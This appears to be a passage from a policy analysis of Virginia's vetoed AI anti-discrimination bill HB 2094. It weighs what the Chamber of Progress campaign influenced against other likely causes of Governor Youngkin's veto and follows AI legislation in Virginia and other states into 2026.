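EPIC and the Consumer Federation wanted to delete the words that excluded people acting in a "commercial or employment context". This would have made clear that the bill covered job applicants, and would have extended it to current employees. They also objected that a company could refuse an appeal if it thought one was not in the person's "best interest". They wanted people to be able to sue. In her letter, Gedye made the same point about appeals but did not ask for a right to sue.

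When Youngkin vetoed the bill, EPIC said it was "pleased" and urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. Its concern about other states was reasonable, because a weak Virginia law on AI might have spread as the state's privacy framework had. Nineteen states had passed consumer privacy laws by then, and as Pluribus News noted, most of them derive from an industry-approved framework that Virginia was the first to pass, in 2021.

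But those who welcomed the veto were gambling on a better bill later, and the early results were poor. In November 2025 Maldonado planned to reintroduce only a narrower version for health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. She was also cautious about letting individuals sue, although Democrats were about to control the whole state government. In February, WHRO Public Media (2026) reported that a House committee was postponing AI bills until 2027 because of fears about broadband funding.

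### The supporters

Youngkin had issued an executive order in 2024 that set AI standards for state agencies and created a task force. Maldonado, a former technology lawyer who once worked at AOL, called the task force helpful but wanted permanent protections against harmful AI that "don't expire depending on who's in office", the Washington Examiner reported. A later governor can cancel an executive order, but the larger difference was who had to follow the rules. Youngkin's standards applied to the state's own use of AI, whereas HB 2094 excluded governments and regulated private companies, so even a permanent version of his order would not have protected an applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

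She also cited social media as a warning about what happens when lawmakers fail to keep up with technology. The comparison explains her urgency but does not show that this bill would have worked.

Maldonado presented the bill as a compromise. According to Andrews, she told a Senate committee that she had worked on it with dozens of stakeholders for more than a year, and that each had won some points and lost others. She also told Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, that she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on audit requirements that seemed too onerous because too few people had the skills to audit AI systems. That probably helps explain why the final version lacked the third-party audits in the January version.

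The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit focused on the risks of generative AI, testified for the bill. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha pointed out in the coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025) that companies could reuse assessments completed under an equivalent law elsewhere. This partly answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, although only Colorado had a comparable law in early 2025. The coalition's analyst Adam Cappio admitted that the bill might put too much of the burden on deployers. Caroli made the same criticism and noted that deployers are often small organizations with little technical experience.

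Some businesses supported the bill too. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate committee they backed the amended version. Miller (2025) also reported Verizon's support in *High-risk AI bill passes in Virginia; consumer groups worry about loopholes*. But Verizon is a very large company that could easily have afforded to comply, so its support does not answer Kovacevich's argument about startups.

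### Existing law and the burden of showing fairness

Thierer told legislators that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal". He was mostly right, and the other camps largely agreed with him. HB 2094 covered only unlawful discrimination, and Gedye worried about weakening the civil rights laws that already applied. The camps disagreed mainly about who should have to look for discrimination, and when.

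Thierer wanted the state to use existing laws as problems appeared, and to fill gaps only after someone had identified them. Under that approach, if hiring software rejected older applicants too often, the applicants or a public agency would have to notice and prove the pattern. Under HB 2094, the employer would have had to assess the risk before using the software and keep a record that the attorney general could demand. Gedye wanted to go further by requiring the developer to test the software for disparate impact and barring its sale if the tests found an impact that the developer could not justify.

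Thierer said that bills like HB 2094 treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". That is wrong about court proceedings, where the attorney general would have had to prove a violation and the presumption would have favored a compliant company. The complaint is fairer about the work required beforehand, since a company would have had to examine its software even if nobody had accused it.

Waiting for complaints works reasonably well when people can tell they've been harmed. Rejected applicants usually can't, which is a good reason to make companies check for harm first, at least for software that makes decisions nobody reviews.

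## What the campaign can be shown to have influenced

Youngkin vetoed the bill, as Chamber of Progress had asked, but several other people and groups also wanted a veto, and he had his own reasons. He set them out in a short message, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025).

### The veto message and the group's reaction

Youngkin began by saying that he supported responsible governance of AI and had already established it through Executive Order 30 of 2024 and a task force of industry experts, though the order did not apply to private companies.

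He also gave an economic reason, warning that HB 2094 could undo his administration's progress by "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". He credited his administration with helping to launch 10,000 startups by August 2024 and with adding thousands of tech jobs, but did not estimate how much of this the bill would undo. He also argued that laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers.

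Youngkin also objected that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would be especially hard on smaller firms and startups without large compliance departments. The complaint about rigidity is only partly fair. Changing the list of consequential decisions or the required documents would have taken new legislation, but the bill relied on the latest versions of recognized standards, as Caroli pointed out in CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, so that part of the rules could have changed without it. Youngkin ended by predicting that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and the availability of new technology in Virginia.

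Brianna January welcomed the veto the same day. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, she said that Virginia had "the highest concentration of tech talent in the country" and that the growth of AI was key to its economic future. Both points come almost word for word from the opening of Kovacevich's article five days earlier. She did not claim credit for the veto in the quoted passage.

### Whose arguments Youngkin used

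The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had written to Youngkin in February, as had Thierer and Melvin in the R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025). The table compares Youngkin's veto message with their letters and Kovacevich's article.

| Argument | Youngkin | Kovacevich | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
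| Existing law already covers the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bill would burden smaller firms or startups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia would lose jobs or investment | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Investment, not jobs |
| Virginia already has an AI order and a task force | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI changes too fast for rigid rules | Yes | No | No | Not directly |
| Compliance could cost $290 million | No | Yes | No | No |
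| The courts would probably strike the bill down | No | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado already regrets its similar law | No | Yes | No | No |

Youngkin and Kovacevich made three of the same arguments, but at least one of the other two groups had also made each of them. All three are also standard objections to business regulation, and a Republican governor proud of his record on startups had little need for a trade group to suggest them. The overlap therefore can't show which letter or article influenced him, or whether any of them did.

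Youngkin used none of the three arguments that only Kovacevich made. Those would have been better evidence of influence. If he had cited the $290 million estimate, for example, he would almost certainly have got it from Chamber of Progress, directly or through the press. Their absence counts only slightly against the group's influence, because a governor can be persuaded by an estimate that he would rather not defend in public.

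Youngkin's wording most closely matches R Street's. Thierer and Melvin quoted Vice President Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill an industry "just as it's taking off", and Youngkin used nearly the same phrase. They also sent copies of their letter to three of Youngkin's aides, including two deputy chiefs of staff. But the phrase is common, and anyone in the governor's office could have heard it from Vance.

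### Other explanations for the veto

Youngkin would probably have vetoed HB 2094 without any campaign. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025) counted 157 vetoes that session. Youngkin's spokesperson said 900 bills had reached his desk, so he vetoed roughly one in six. The rate was surely much higher for bills that nearly every Republican legislator had opposed, since the 900 included many that nobody disputed. Newsday (2025) reported that Youngkin's vetoes blocked Democrats from reviving proposals that had failed the year before, so conflict between him and the legislature was routine by then.

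Governor Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments (Andrews 2025, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*), as he did with 160 others. If the burden on startups had been his main concern, he could have proposed an exemption for them. His veto suggests that he objected to the whole framework or saw no point in negotiating over it with Democrats.

Youngkin issued his executive order on AI in January 2024, according to Quinlan's *Virginia governor vetoes AI discrimination bill that would have protected consumers*. He had therefore settled on an approach to AI a year before Maldonado filed HB 2094, but the order did not commit him to a veto. After the bill passed, Andrews reported that Youngkin had taken no public position on it. On March 19, the day Kovacevich's article appeared, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Youngkin was still reviewing bills. He could therefore still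 have been open to persuasion, but a spokesperson might well have said the same if he had already decided.

The Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation is another plausible cause of the veto. Andrews observed that the veto aligned Youngkin with the White House and the Republican Congress. Caroli called Virginia's Republican majority and the administration's stance the "true reason", but Democrats controlled the legislature, and she offered no evidence from the governor's office. Youngkin mentioned neither Trump nor Vance. Still, a Republican governor had an obvious reason not to sign the first broad AI law of Trump's second term, and this explanation requires much less guesswork than attributing the veto to a trade group's article.

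The consumer groups probably made the veto easier without causing it. They had called the bill too weak, so Youngkin could expect little praise from them for signing it or criticism for rejecting it. But he used none of their objections about loopholes, and his own objections were that the bill was too strict.

Chamber of Progress is center-left, unlike the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and R Street, so Governor Youngkin could have cited it to show that opposition to the bill crossed party lines, but he did not.

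### Evidence of lobbying

No known public record shows that anyone from Chamber of Progress met Youngkin or his staff about HB 2094, or how much the group spent on lobbying in Virginia.

Chamber of Progress had a lobbyist, Brianna January, in place eleven weeks before Maldonado filed the bill. The Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), a nonprofit that publishes political disclosures, reports in *Brianna January* (2024) that she registered on October 21, 2024, to lobby on "technological innovation". That description is broad enough to cover HB 2094 and almost any other issue that concerns a technology company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's entry in VPAP's *Lobbyists Employed* is more specific and names legislation regulating the use of AI.

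Brianna January also sent the House technology committee a written comment for its January 20, 2025, meeting, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/20/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025). The entry does not name a bill. If she was writing about HB 2094, she did not persuade the committee, which approved the bill a week later.

A 2025 spending report covering the whole campaign should exist, because the Code of Virginia's *§ 2.2-426. Lobbyist reporting; penalty* requires lobbyists to report their expenditures by July 1 for the 12 months ending in April. The report might not reveal much, because lobbyists do not have to name the bills they worked on. According to VPAP's *Bills/Issues*, fewer than one in five clients name them.

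Chamber of Progress is not among the twenty largest spenders in VPAP's *Lobbying Spending and Gifts in Virginia*, where the lowest figure is $180,817. Airbnb, which the group counted as a partner later in 2025, is listed at $349,707. VPAP does not state what period the list covers or what Airbnb lobbied about, so little about this campaign can be inferred from it. The group may have had access to the governor's office that these incomplete disclosures do not show.

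### Influence on the press

The campaign's influence on news coverage is much easier to show. On March 20, four days before Youngkin's deadline, the Washington Examiner quoted Kovacevich's "ghost town" warning and his $1.71 billion valuation of Virginia's AI sector. Its reporter evidently copied the words from Kovacevich's article in Cardinal News, because the quotation repeats a typing error in the article that runs "data centers" and "fintech" together.

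After the veto, Pluribus News repeated the ghost town line and attributed it to the unnamed leader of an "industry-backed group". CIO Dive wrote that the group's analysis had "found" the $290 million figure. It reported that dozens of tech companies backed the group but did not explain how the analyst had reached the estimate.

Only the Washington Examiner's article appeared early enough to affect Youngkin's decision, and nothing shows that he or his staff read it. The later coverage may have mattered more outside Virginia, where legislators who read about the veto in CIO Dive would have seen a very doubtful cost estimate without a caveat.

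### Virginia after the veto

The House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025, when the General Assembly met to consider the governor's vetoes. VPAP's *HB2094* records the outcome but no tally. If the same members voted as in February, Maldonado would have needed 14 more votes in the House and six more in the Senate to override it, nearly all from Republicans. In its *Virginia Viewpoint* (2025), the law firm Cozen O'Connor counted only two successful overrides that day and attributed the survival of most vetoes to the two-thirds vote required to override.

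Shortly before the veto, Maldonado said she was ready to bring the bill back the next year. By November 2025, after Democrats had won the governorship, she was planning about a dozen technology bills, including the version of HB 2094 limited to health care. She told Fisher Phillips it would still deal with impact assessments. It is unclear whether she filed it.

A broad bill would have had little chance in 2026 anyway. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia could lose more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, responded by ruling out any AI bill that conflicted with Virginia's consumer data law, imposed a significant cost that the state budget did not cover,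 or endangered the broadband money.

Hayes's committee postponed most of the bills before it, including Maldonado's bill on chatbots that encourage self-harm and Senator Saddam Salim's bill on health insurers' use of AI. Maldonado blamed the "chilling effect" of Trump's order. Salim blamed the federal government in February, but by the spring he had changed his mind and told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution.

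Some evidence supports Salim's second explanation. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that Hayes also told reporters many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and that "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". The new governor, Abigail Spanberger, was cautious too. Her spokesperson said her office was working with sponsors so that AI bills would protect workers, fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business, and take account of the threat to broadband funding.

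The bills that passed were narrower. Legislators created an AI safety advisory board, expanded the state's work against AI fraud and ordered a study of AI policies at public colleges. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* also records the enactment of a Hayes bill on independent verification organizations. If these organizations check AI systems, they could eventually supply the auditors Maldonado had said were scarce.

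Neither Cardinal News nor VPM News mentions Chamber of Progress in its account of the 2026 session, and the group has no known public statement on that year's Virginia bills. Democrats shelved the bills themselves, mostly citing a threat from Washington, so there is no good reason to credit the group with the result.

Spanberger has since created her own AI task force and, in September 2026, asked Congress for a national framework, according to Newsroom America's *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026). In November, she and Democratic legislators announced a 2027 agenda that includes tougher AI oversight, according to Schmidt and Heckt's *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (2026).

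The most relevant proposal is a ban on using AI to set wages and salaries, in Newsroom America's *Spanberger and Democratic Leaders Preview 2027 "Moving Virginia Forward" Agenda* (2026). The ban would protect current employees, whom HB 2094 probably left out, and would prohibit a practice instead of requiring companies to assess its risks. But it applies only to pay, and the published outlines of the agenda contain nothing like HB 2094's general rules for jobs, loans and housing.

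### Other states

Pluribus News saw the veto as a sign of a growing backlash against AI regulation and expected it to encourage opponents elsewhere. The publication also predicted that Republican states would not adopt Colorado's approach and might diverge much further from Democratic ones.

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed. He told Pluribus News that bills were failing because of short sessions and budget crises, and that nobody had expected strong laws from states such as Texas. He said bills he considered strong were still alive in California, Massachusetts and New York. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he said, though he thought industry had tried to create the impression that they were.

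Texas is good evidence of a backlash but not of Virginia's influence. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, abandoned his Colorado-style bill in March, before Youngkin acted, and replaced it with one that placed much lighter requirements on private companies. Similar bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were also dead or apparently dead by the time Pluribus News reported the veto. Chamber of Progress had lobbied against Maryland's bill, but the timing makes it unlikely that the Virginia veto caused any of them to fail.

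Over the following year, the prediction about broad bills held up better than Scherer's doubts. *The State of State AI 2025*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that legislators had moved away from framework laws like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules. Only about 9% of the bills the forum tracked became law, and most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment.

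States continued to regulate AI. Connecticut, where a 2025 bill had faced a veto threat, passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2026. Its subjects include companion chatbots, the marking of synthetic content and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The law also requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they use automated decision tools, and it gives people rights over the personal data involved. Unlike HB 2094, it does not emphasize a right to appeal, according to Rachel Marmor, a lawyer at Holland & Knight who spoke to S&P Global.

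Connecticut's law supports part of each view. Democratic states kept legislating, as Scherer had predicted, but the model Virginia had tried to adopt was losing ground, as Pluribus News said. Marmor said that many states avoided broad algorithmic discrimination bills in 2026 because of federal pressure to deregulate. That pressure affected every state and began before Youngkin's decision, so it explains the retreat better than Virginia's veto does.
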